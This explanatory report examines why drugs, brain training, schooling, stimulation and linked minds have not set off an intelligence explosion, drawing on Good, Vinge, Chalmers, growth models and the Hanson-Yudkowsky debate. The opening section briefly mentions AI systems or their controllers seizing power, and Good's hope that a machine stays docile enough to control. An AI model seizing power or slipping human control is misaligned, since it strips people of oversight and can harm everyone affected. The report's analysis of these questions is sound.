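# Why human augmentation and networked thinking have not led to an intelligence explosion

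## What is an intelligence explosion, and why might enhanced humans start one?

An intelligence explosion is a process in which gains in intelligence speed up further gains, so intelligence rises far beyond the human level in a short time. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about artificial intelligence, traced the idea to a 1959 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The timeline also includes a forerunner, Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities soon after they appeared. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes both the prospect of much longer healthy lives and the danger that AI systems, or the people who control them, seize power.

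Most writing on the subject concerns computers, but the definition doesn't require one. People have long raised their own thinking ability with schooling, writing, drugs and instruments, and they now try to do so with brain implants, genetic selection and AI assistants. The term "augmentation" covers all these methods, whether they work inside the body or outside it. Networked cognition is thinking done by several people, or by people and machines, over communication links. If augmented or linked people used their extra ability to produce still better augmentation, the gains might compound.

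That mechanism is called recursive self-improvement. A system improves itself or its successor, and the improvement also increases its ability to make the next one. A takeoff is the period in which ability rises from about human level to far above it, and it is rapid if it takes months or a few years. Recursive self-improvement can occur without a takeoff, since each round may add very little.

### Good's argument about machines

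Good (1965) gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine surpasses people at that too.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than people can.
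4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The fourth step needs more support than Good gave it, and the philosopher David Chalmers supplied some. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argued that a machine cleverer than any human can design something cleverer than the best machine that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, its successor must be cleverer than it is. Similar reasoning applies to each later machine. Chalmers made two assumptions explicit, that intelligence is a quantity one can compare between systems and that each system does what it is capable of doing. He called anything that stops a system from using its capacity a "defeater",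 such as a disaster, disinclination or active prevention. He allowed decades for the step from slightly above the best human to as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse.

Good's reasoning, and not just his wording, is about machines. The British computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He added that a machine could improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. Both replies depend on the fact that more money buys more hardware for a machine, whereas nobody can double a brain by spending twice as much on it.

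Until an ultraintelligent machine arrived, Good expected people and computers working very closely together to produce the best intellectual feats, with the computer serving a mathematician as "rough paper". In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) asked what would happen if machines reached a limit. He wrote that the main hope of explosive progress would then lie with "specially bred men and women". He thought there was probably no such limit, and that if there was one, it might last only until the bred geniuses attacked the problem. By "explosive" he meant science moving far faster than it ever had, which is a weaker claim than people breeding ever cleverer people in a loop. His dates were wrong, since he guessed 1978 in the earlier essay and in the later one thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000.

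### Vinge's routes, and the case for amplifying people

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave humans a much larger role. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used "the Singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway he expected to follow. He listed four ways in which it might come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
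- large computer networks which, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between computers and humans so intimate that the users themselves reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological means of improving the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these routes leaves people out. Vinge held that all but the biological route depend on better computer hardware. Based on the hardware trend, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He later published a list, summarised by Gizmodo, that added a fifth route, the worldwide mass of small embedded processors.

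Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name Intelligence Amplification, and thought it very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. His main reason was that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. A designer who builds on a working mind doesn't have to find out what a mind is and then construct all of it, as an AI researcher must. He added that amplification was already under way, mostly unnoticed by the people doing it, because every improvement in finding and passing on information is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. He recommended modest projects: chess tournaments open to mixed teams of humans and computers, portable network access, and software that would let a group work as a single "combination organism". This last aim was close to the programme for augmenting human intellect that the engineer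 Douglas Engelbart had begun three decades before.

Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why progress would accelerate. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each trial has to happen in the real world. People can simulate the trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such simulations much faster would shorten the timescale again, and it would produce minds more capable than itself.

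According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with the machines they have made. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* adds a biological argument. It lists resources that evolution never had, including wires, radios and practically unlimited energy, so a brain that needed more food than our ancestors could get might be practical now.

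Vinge's case is strongest for the first step. Starting from a working brain saves the labour of inventing one, but it does not ensure that the second and third improvements will follow quickly. In 1993, he thought that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If he was right, that pair was superhuman by the usual measure, yet no runaway followed. High scores alone do not drive the process, which depends on whether the pair can design a better workstation, or a better partner for it, and how much sooner than before.

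### The improvement loop

A better mind designs a better enhancement, which produces a still better mind to design the next one. In people, each cycle involves designing a change, applying it, testing whether it improved thinking without serious harm, and having the enhanced people work on the next design. The generation time is the length of one cycle. It need not be as long as a human generation, though it is close to that for changes made to embryos.

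The loop's outcome depends on the gain per turn, the time per turn, and how fast gains get harder to find. Chalmers gives an example in which all three are favourable. Suppose that machine designers need two years of their own thinking time to produce successors that are twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The successors also need two years of thinking time, but at double speed that takes one calendar year. The next turn takes six months, the one after that three, and the endless series adds up to four years. In this model, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within that time. Chalmers noted that physical limits would end this growth, though perhaps only far beyond human capacity.

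Changing just one number can prevent the explosion. If each gain stays at 10% but each turn takes 25 years, because the enhanced person has to grow up before designing anything, intelligence takes about 180 years to double. That is steady compound growth, too slow to call an explosion. If the turns keep getting quicker, as Chalmers has them, but each gain is half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started, however fast the turns come. The pattern does not depend on these percentages, which are invented. "10% more intelligent" has no agreed meaning for people, since an IQ score mainly measures where someone stands relative to others.

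Much of the theoretical dispute is about how the gains change from one round of improvement to the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself. The process also requires people who are willing to continue it. Chalmers's defeaters apply to human designers as much as to artificial ones, and people may decline or forbid an enhancement for reasons unrelated to whether it works.

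### The puzzle in two forms

People have been improving their means of thinking for centuries, and many of the improvements helped to produce later ones. The people who built computers learned from printed books, and engineers now use computers to design computers. This appears to be the kind of feedback loop that could cause an intelligence explosion, so the puzzle is why it has not done so.

Some writers would reject the question as it stands. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted at length in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, holds that human intelligence resides mostly in civilisation, which has been improving itself for a long time. In a paper summarised by the blogger brandonwie (2026) in *The Next Intelligence Explosion Is Social, Not Computational*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue that every major intelligence explosion of the past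 came from new forms of social organisation. They use "explosion" for something that need not be quick. The stricter definition requires a short time, and under it we still have to explain why the improvement has not been faster.

The puzzle also arises for imagined futures in which implants, enhanced people and linked minds are ordinary, yet life is still recognisable and no intelligence explosion has occurred. Its absence is harder to explain in these futures than in our own history. The easiest explanation for our history is that human enhancement has so far been too weak to matter, but these futures assume that strong enhancement works.

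Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, observed that many writers of hard science fiction feel obliged to deal with the Singularity, if only to explain why they can keep it partly offstage. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about intelligence amplification. His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place thousands of years after progress in hardware and software has levelled off. He suggested that this could happen because hardware designers run out of inventiveness or because programmers find that they cannot manage complexity beyond a certain limit.

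Two years later, Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described a fuller version, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". Ever larger software projects fail, buyers stop wanting faster machines that no one can use fully, manufacturers slow down, and research that depended on new machines stagnates, all without any physical barrier. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He suggested that his novel *Rainbows End* might show the hopeful trends in a future without a Singularity, but added that readers might think some of its characters were becoming more than human.

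The Future of Life Institute set a similar task in its 2022 *Worldbuilding competition*, which asked for plausible and hopeful accounts of the year 2045. It offered up to $100,000 in prizes, and 144 teams from 44 countries entered. The rules required that artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as a person across all tasks, had existed for at least five years by 2045. The United States, the European Union and China had to be in an uneasy balance of power, and there could have been no major war or other global catastrophe. Entrants wrote a year-by-year timeline starting in 2022 and two short pieces about a day in someone's life.

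Several entries put enhanced people into these worlds. Mako Yass's winning entry includes a form of mind uploading that augments intelligence, and David Wood's, which appeared online as *Mind phones, healthy 135-year olds, superintelligent AI that sets us lessons*, includes mind phones. *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) reproduced the contest's first question, which was how each world had kept its AI safe and under control. A safe world can still change beyond recognition in a year. Yass told the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast that he entered mainly because he had seen other people call the brief impossible to meet.

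### The explanations on offer

Five explanations recur, and each bears on a different part of the loop.

- Brains are hard to alter, because evolution has already tuned them and, as *The biological intelligence explosion* has it, neurons themselves set hard limits.
- Improvements take years to verify, since an enhancement may need most of a childhood or a career to show its benefits and harms.
- Linked minds gain little from the link, because people still have to understand, check and agree with one another.
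- Each advance makes the next one harder, so that cleverer people face problems that have grown in step with them.
- Hardware more powerful than a brain came late, and until it existed there was nothing for a takeoff to run on.

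## What do theories of recursive self-improvement predict for humans?

Most of these explanations turn on how much faster ability improves when there is already more of it. Theorists usually express this as an equation. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes it as the common starting point for models of AI systems that build their own successors, but nothing in it is specific to machines:

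dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level of ability, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, r, determines how strongly present ability raises the rate of improvement.

### Three kinds of growth

- If r is below 1, doubling ability less than doubles the rate of improvement, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth, like compound interest.
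- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The times add up to a finite total, so ability passes every finite level by a definite date.

Suppose k is 0.1 and ability starts at 1. The solutions are A = (1 + 0.05t)² for r = 0.5, A = e^(0.1t) for r = 1, and A = 1/(1 − 0.05t)² for r = 1.5.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
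| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

At time 10, the fastest case is less than twice as high as the slowest, and someone with rough measurements might not be able to tell them apart. The date of the runaway also depends on k. With r = 1.5, lowering k to 0.001 moves the runaway from time 20 to time 2,000. A world that has had no intelligence explosion may therefore have r below 1, or r above 1 and a very slow start.

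Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual claim is that the curve fits for a while, perhaps across a huge range of ability, until some limit applies. He shows that the power law is only one possible form. For example, if the rate of improvement is proportional to A log A, growth overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity. The same is true of many feedback loops whose generation time cannot shrink towards zero.

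The equation also leaves out the most pessimistic possibility, that ability levels off, as it does when each gain is half the size of the last. Under kA^r, ability rises without limit however small r is, although growth may keep slowing.

### What sets the exponent

Economists have a model of research that shows where r might come from. Charles Jones published it in 1995, with A standing for the level of technology:

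dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much they lose by duplicating one another's work. At λ = 1 they lose nothing, and at λ = 0.5 doubling their number raises their output by only 41%. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

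If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so technology cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed past exponential growth to technology allowing the population to grow, and with it the number of researchers.

Models of AI research change one assumption. They suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that the amount of research labour equals the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

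dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power held constant, this becomes the standard growth equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. The growth rate keeps rising when λ is greater than β, meaning that extra research labour adds more than the growing difficulty of ideas takes away. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.25. If β is 1, r is 0.75 and the growth rate falls. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since A measures how efficiently the machines work, not how clever they are.

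The equation L = CA, in which research labour is the product of computing power and software efficiency, is the step that matters for people. A more efficient AI program can run on every available computer at once, so a gain in efficiency immediately increases research labour. For humans, C would be the number of researchers and A the ability that augmentation gives them. Each gain would have to reach researchers and raise their output in the same proportion. Most human inventions do much less. For example, a better steel alloy improves technology but doesn't improve metallurgists' thinking.

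Writing L = CA^θ makes the assumption adjustable, where θ (theta) measures how much of each gain returns as research labour. The exponent is then r = 1 + θλ − β. Setting θ = 1 gives the machine case, and θ = 0 gives Jones's model with a fixed number of researchers. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, runaway growth requires θ to exceed two-thirds.

Theories of recursive self-improvement assume that each improvement helps produce the next, and some kinds of augmentation come closer to meeting this assumption than others. New software can reach every researcher within months, but it speeds up only the tasks it can perform. A drug that sharpened adult thinking would help working scientists, but the next gain would require another drug that added to the first one's effect. Genetic selection would affect only people not yet born, few of whom would choose to work on genetic selection. Whole brain emulation,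 a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works, comes closest because people could copy the emulated researchers and run them on more hardware. An enhancement that stays in a living body can meet the assumption only if it spreads widely, improves most research work, and leads enough of its users to develop the next one.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers found a similar condition by a different method. His argument for an explosion depends on the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If designers 10% more intelligent can always produce successors another 10% more intelligent, the gains compound. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only for as many steps as superintelligence requires. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 steps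 of 10% are enough.

By itself, this gives only r = 1, because equal percentage gains at equal intervals are ordinary exponential growth. To argue that superintelligence would come soon, Chalmers adds the premise that the machines run on hardware much faster than the brain. That premise would not hold for enhanced people unless their enhancements also sped up their neurons.

The thesis could fail in several ways. Human intelligence might already be near an upper limit. People might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, so the process would never start. The gains might shrink at each step, or intelligence might have little to do with skill at design. Chalmers regards shrinking gains as perhaps the most serious of these structural obstacles. He replies that small differences in ability can produce large differences in results. Alan Turing, for example, helped develop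 the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

That example supports the thesis better for machines than for people. The cleverest humans have designed computers but not a cleverer human. If neither Turing nor the average person can redesign a brain, Turing's greater intelligence doesn't help with that task. Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent results, as they usually can with a computer program. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, though he allows that genetic engineering might make it so.

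He also accepts that enhanced brains could start an intelligence explosion, but he expects the biological core to limit their speed and design. Brain enhancement would then be at best a first stage, before designers replaced the biological part or built something entirely new. He therefore does not predict a long series of ever cleverer biological people.

### Reinvesting the gains

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the possible returns on reinvested ability with the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to fewer than one. This average, called the multiplication factor, was 1.0006 in Fermi's reactor, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. With the same factor, it would have doubled every tenth of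 a second if a few of the neutrons had not emerged after a delay.

Yudkowsky describes three outcomes for minds that reinvest their ability:

- **A factor below 1** produces a fizzle. Each further improvement costs far more than the last, and the process soon stops. In this scenario people also try genetic engineering, drugs, brain-computer interfaces and even cloning Einstein. They find that most of intelligence is either impossible to reproduce or not worth the cost, and life continues much as before for centuries.
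- **A factor slightly above 1** produces steady growth like that of the world economy, in which no single mind contributes more than a tiny part.
- **A factor far above 1**, with little delay between rounds, produces an intelligence explosion.

Human history looks like the second outcome, yet Yudkowsky expects the third for machines. Much of his evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it did to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are also about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly a fifth of the body's energy. If extra brain tissue had brought little benefit, more efficient designs would have led to smaller brains that did the same work. Brains grew instead, which suggests that better designs made extra tissue more worthwhile.

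This is reasonable evidence that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve on the way to the human level. It is less reliable as a measure of how the difficulty changed, because the pressure on our ancestors to be clever probably increased over the same period and may have hidden some of the difficulty, as Yudkowsky recognises. There is also a selection effect, since nobody exists to study evolution on planets where it stalled. Finally, the record covers natural selection acting on brains over millions of years, so how well people could improve their own brains is a separate question.

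### Did humans ever close the loop?

If returns on intelligence are so high, centuries of science should arguably have set off an explosion already. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the blog posts in which Yudkowsky had answered this point five years earlier, in an argument with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky's answer is that humans have improved almost everything except the organ that makes the improvements. He separates five levels:

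1. the process that builds the brain, which for humans is natural selection;
2. the brain's own circuitry;
3. knowledge about how to find things out, such as the scientific method;
4. ordinary knowledge, such as how gravity works;
5. practical tasks, such as building a bridge.

Human discoveries at the bottom three levels have helped produce more discoveries at those levels, but they have hardly changed the top two. The person who discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, could not rewire a brain to follow it. But if an AI system wrote a better method of storing memories and installed it in itself, a practical task at level five would have changed the machinery at level two. The system could then use the improved machinery on its next task.

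Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) uses bonds to explain the difference between one-off and recursive improvement. A bond that pays $500 a year raises its owner's total earnings in a straight line. If the owner puts all their earnings into more bonds, their yearly income rises with the total they have earned, and that total grows exponentially. On this view, a one-off enhancement such as a memory drug is like a single bond. It helps for years, but it makes the next drug easier to find only through the slightly better work of the people who take it.

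Yudkowsky also said he could believe that if a series of such drugs reached the public, each adding five IQ points, the world economy's doubling time would fall from about fifteen years to about seven. Annual growth would rise from under 5% to more than 10%, which would be a huge change but not an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he added that if human brains stayed as they are, and nothing else allowed minds to reinvest their gains, this century's changes might be about as large as the last century's.

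This answer explains why printing and science did not cause a takeoff and why enhancement has been slow. Yudkowsky compares the brain to undocumented "spaghetti code", a programmer's term for a program so tangled that any change may break something else. Reading the brain takes great medical ingenuity, and editing it takes even more. In terms of the growth model, he claims that θ has been close to zero for the brain itself. If he is right, the absence of an explosion among humans would be weak evidence about r for a machine that can edit its own program.

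### Culture, mate choice and computers

Hanson tested this account against the historical record. He argued that if changes to the process doing the improving matter most, the biggest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next biggest with innovations such as sex, writing and science. The record does not fit this prediction well. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first animals, none matches natural selection or culture, and perhaps two belong with innovations such as sex. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar factors, although Yudkowsky's view implies that the arrival of humans should have raised them by far more than the other two.

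Hanson also disputed the causes. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve crops. Scientific thinking arose in many places without starting an industrial revolution, and he suspected that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large, dense economy could support. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into his theory. Farming might have mattered because it fed more people, and therefore more thinkers. The fossil comparison is weak evidence, as Hanson partly conceded, because the early record is poor. The comparison of farming and industry is stronger evidence that much of the growth in human capability came from larger populations and accumulated detail, without any change to the brain.

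Hanson argued more generally that being able to change one's own mind does not mean knowing how to improve it. He compared minds to cities, whose parts depend on one another so closely that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole, and which improve through many small changes. If brains are like that, a person with perfect tools for editing neurons would still have to discover which edits help.

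Commenters on the original posts raised sexual selection. Our ancestors used their brains to choose mates, and if they preferred clever ones, each generation's brains helped to shape the next. This feedback loop is real but weak, because people who choose witty partners increase the selection pressure for wit without knowing which genes produce it or what change would be useful next. Useful mutations still arise by chance, so greater intelligence in one generation does little to speed up the search for improvements in the next.

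Computers are harder for Yudkowsky to set aside, because they help to design their successors and people now do much of their thinking with them. This report counts tools outside the body as augmentation, so part of the enhanced person has already been redesigned many times. Yudkowsky responds that the brain still does the essential work, which people underrate because they can't observe it in themselves. He may well be right about how the work is divided, but if computers do any of the research, the loop is partly closed and θ is above zero.

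A partly closed loop can speed up progress without causing an explosion. If a computer takes over half of a project and becomes infinitely fast, the project takes half as long, because people still have to do the rest. Such cases are hard to describe with Yudkowsky's definition. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he defined adding recursion as replacing a formula in which the level depends only on time with one in which the current level determines the rate of growth. A critic answered that this is either true of a system or not, so it makes no sense to call Engelbart's programme "not recursive enough". The growth model with θ avoids this problem because the strength of the loop is a matter of degree in it.

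### What would count against the theory?

Yudkowsky's theory exempts only people whose brains stay the same. He explicitly counts genetically engineered humans and humans with brain-computer interfaces among the systems that might improve themselves, so his theory would apply to people if they could redesign their brains repeatedly. The theory may therefore be more testable than it looks, even though it exempts unmodified humans, the only intelligent species we can observe.

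In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that a process applied to itself should "either flatline or blow up". Steady progress would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he thought very unlikely. A long run of moderate, regular gains would therefore count against his argument, provided that the system was redesigning its own thinking without outside help. For humans, such a run might be five or six rounds in which people with one brain enhancement designed the next, with each round adding about as much as the last.

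Failure is harder to use as evidence. If the gains faded after two rounds, a defender of the theory could say that the people had not been intelligent enough to begin with, just as Yudkowsky said that existing AI systems were too weak to sustain the process. For the test to be fair, Yudkowsky would have to specify the necessary starting level in advance. For AI, he thought it lay far above an improved optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, and significantly below a very fast copy of the mathematician John von Neumann. No enhanced human is likely to be clearly above that range, so if the gains faded, that would count against the theory without refuting it.

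The value of r also depends on how progress is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of winning, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. The same progress can therefore suggest r = 0 on one scale and r = 1 on the other. IQ scores don't solve this problem, since they mainly rank people. If two scales rise without limit together, growth that runs to infinity on one also does so on the other, but no finite set of observations can establish whether growth will run to infinity. If growth need not follow a power law, a process can show increasing returns for years and still level off.

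The two sides also disagree about what past growth can show. Hanson prefers the "outside view", in which he forecasts an event from the record of similar events and distrusts theories devised for that event. Yudkowsky replies with a point the economist Robert Lucas made about inflation, that a regular pattern can break down when the conditions that produced it change. All the growth curves in human history come from brains of roughly constant design, so he doesn't expect them to hold for minds that can alter their own design. Both warnings are sound, but neither gives a value for r.

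Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed growth curves and say which ones history had already ruled out. For humans, that means estimating λ, β and θ separately. If an enhancement returned nearly all its gains to research (θ close to 1) and progress still slowed, β would have to be larger than λ, and nobody could use the closed-loop argument to explain the result away. If progress slowed while θ was small, the result would be weak evidence about what a fully closed loop could do.

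## How much can a human brain be improved today?

An improvement loop needs a first gain to build on, so the size of the gains now available matters as much as the value of r. Researchers usually measure the effect of an enhancement in standard deviations, and one standard deviation equals 15 points on an IQ test. If a drug has an effect of 0.2, the average person who takes it does as well as someone at about the 58th percentile of those who don't. That would equal 3 IQ points if the drug improved everything an IQ test measures, but most of the effects of drugs, training and brain stimulation are on narrower abilities, such as recalling a list of words.

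### Stimulant drugs

Most research on "smart drugs" concerns three prescription stimulants: methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), modafinil, and dextroamphetamine, the main ingredient of Adderall. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of 47 placebo-controlled studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations overall and methylphenidate by 0.21. Dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect.

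Methylphenidate improved recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42) most, while modafinil's clearest benefit was in updating information held in memory (0.28). An earlier meta-analysis of 48 studies and 1,409 people, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), also found small gains from methylphenidate and amphetamine. With this much evidence, a large effect on these skills would very likely have shown up.

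Inventing an enhancement is more like searching a huge number of combinations for one that works than like recalling a word list. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues tested the drugs on a search task of this kind, the knapsack problem. A person sees items, each with a weight and a value, and has to find the most valuable selection that fits within a weight limit. Every extra item doubles the number of possible selections. Forty people aged 18 to 35 each attended four sessions, taking a placebo at one and a different drug at each of the others, without knowing which was which.

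People worked harder on the drugs. Methylphenidate added about 29 seconds per problem, so they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones after a placebo. On average, people on the drugs also moved items in and out of the bag more often. But each move achieved less, the final selections were worth slightly less, and people were no more likely to find the best one. The first full bag people tried was more random, which suggests a less systematic search.

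People whose moves were better than average after the placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, and weaker performers tended to rise above it. Random measurement error would make the two rankings less similar, but it wouldn't normally reverse them. This is one experiment with single doses, and regular users may adjust the dose to suit themselves. But if the pattern holds more widely, stimulants would be a poor choice for the most able researchers.

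*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) reports a trial closer to ordinary student life. In it, 75 students studied four short texts and took an exam on them a day later. Some took methylphenidate before studying, some took it before the exam, and the rest took only placebos. Their average grades out of 10 were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4, differences that chance could easily explain. But with about 25 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed a gain as small as the one Roberts and colleagues found.

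### Brain training and schooling

Working memory holds and manipulates a few pieces of information at a time, such as the digits in a mental sum. Its capacity correlates so closely with reasoning ability (about 0.85, after correction for measurement error) that psychologists hoped to raise intelligence with memory exercises. Training does improve working memory itself. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (Syed, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combined six meta-analyses of memory exercises, video games, mindfulness and physical activity, and found an average effect size of 0.335. No type of training did significantly better than the others.

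Working memory training helps less on tests that are less like the training exercises. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 studies in which training improved performance by about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks very similar to the exercises, about 0.3 on other measures of working memory, and less than 0.1 on verbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

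Psychologists call improvement in a skill only loosely related to the one practised "far transfer". Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, looked for it in memory training, video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. The raw average effect size was 0.12. It fell to zero when they corrected for unpublished results and kept only studies in which the comparison group did some other activity. They also found almost no real variation between kinds of training, which makes it unlikely that a better kind remains to be found. Their evidence on chess is thin because only three samples met the stricter standard.

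Brain training does not seem to improve reasoning even when it lasts much longer than eight hours, the median length of the programmes in one review. In *Training Working Memory for Two Years*, Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm (2022) compared 112 students who practised memory tasks regularly for two years, starting in ninth grade, with 113 students who did not practise. The trained group gained 2.37 standard deviations more on the practised tasks taken together, a very large difference. Their advantage in reasoning was 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

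The study was flawed because Watrin and colleagues did not assign students to the groups at random, and many of the trained students dropped out. But if the keenest students stayed, that would tend to exaggerate the benefit of training, and the study still found none. The students most likely learned to use their existing memory more efficiently without gaining capacity. Watrin and colleagues also doubt that even a heavy programme of extra practice could change working memory, because everyone already exercises it all day.

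Schooling has a better record. A meta-analysis of more than 600,000 people, described in *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, found that each additional year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. The gain is smaller at later stages of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the estimates as 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education.

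Even the last of these figures may be too high, because young adults choose how long to stay in higher education, and the abler ones tend to stay longer. Adjusting for an earlier IQ test only partly corrects for this, because the test contains error. Studies of early schooling can avoid the problem by using natural experiments, such as the cut-off date that puts children of nearly the same age in different school years. In any case, the people who design brain enhancements have usually had about twenty years of education already, and another year of study would take a year away from their research.

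### Electrical and magnetic stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp and is meant to make the brain cells underneath more responsive. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials in which both groups did the same mental training, but one received real stimulation and the other a sham current. The real current improved working memory by a further 0.19 standard deviations. The effect was clear on the tasks people had practised, but on other memory tasks it was smaller and compatible with no effect.

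Magnetic stimulation has done little more. Across 53 studies of healthy people, repeated high-frequency pulses raised accuracy on mental tasks by an average of 0.12. *Prolonged intermittent theta burst stimulation targeting the left prefrontal cortex and cerebellum* (Xu, Nikolin and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer pattern of pulses and found no effect on executive functions, the mental skills people use to plan and control their attention.

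A more promising result comes from mathematics. In *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) taught 72 young adults new arithmetic procedures over five days. During practice, one group received a randomly varying current over the front of the brain, another received it further back, and a third received sham stimulation. The first group solved the calculation problems, which initially took around three seconds, about half a second faster than the sham group.

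The benefit went mainly to people with weaker connections between the frontal and parietal regions, who would normally learn such procedures more slowly. In the knapsack experiment, too, the drugs helped weaker performers more than stronger ones. Such methods may be valuable in schools and clinics, but they would do more to narrow the gap between people than to raise the highest level of human ability.

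### Why the easy gains are small

An evolutionary argument suggests that we should expect results like these. Its supporters call it Algernon's law, after Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant, but only for a time. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who advocates human enhancement, explains the reasoning in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. If evolution could have made a change to the human brain but did not, the change probably would not have helped our ancestors leave more descendants overall. So if intelligence did help them leave more descendants, a change that raises intelligence but that evolution did not make probably either has a drawback that cancels the benefit or is one that natural selection could not have produced.

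Stimulants fit Algernon's law well. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine work by increasing the action of dopamine and noradrenaline, which the brain already makes. Mutations could have permanently raised the activity of both chemicals, and if that had improved thinking without drawbacks, the higher activity would probably be normal by now. The law therefore predicts a trade-off, and Bowman and colleagues found one: the drugs increased people's effort but lowered its quality.

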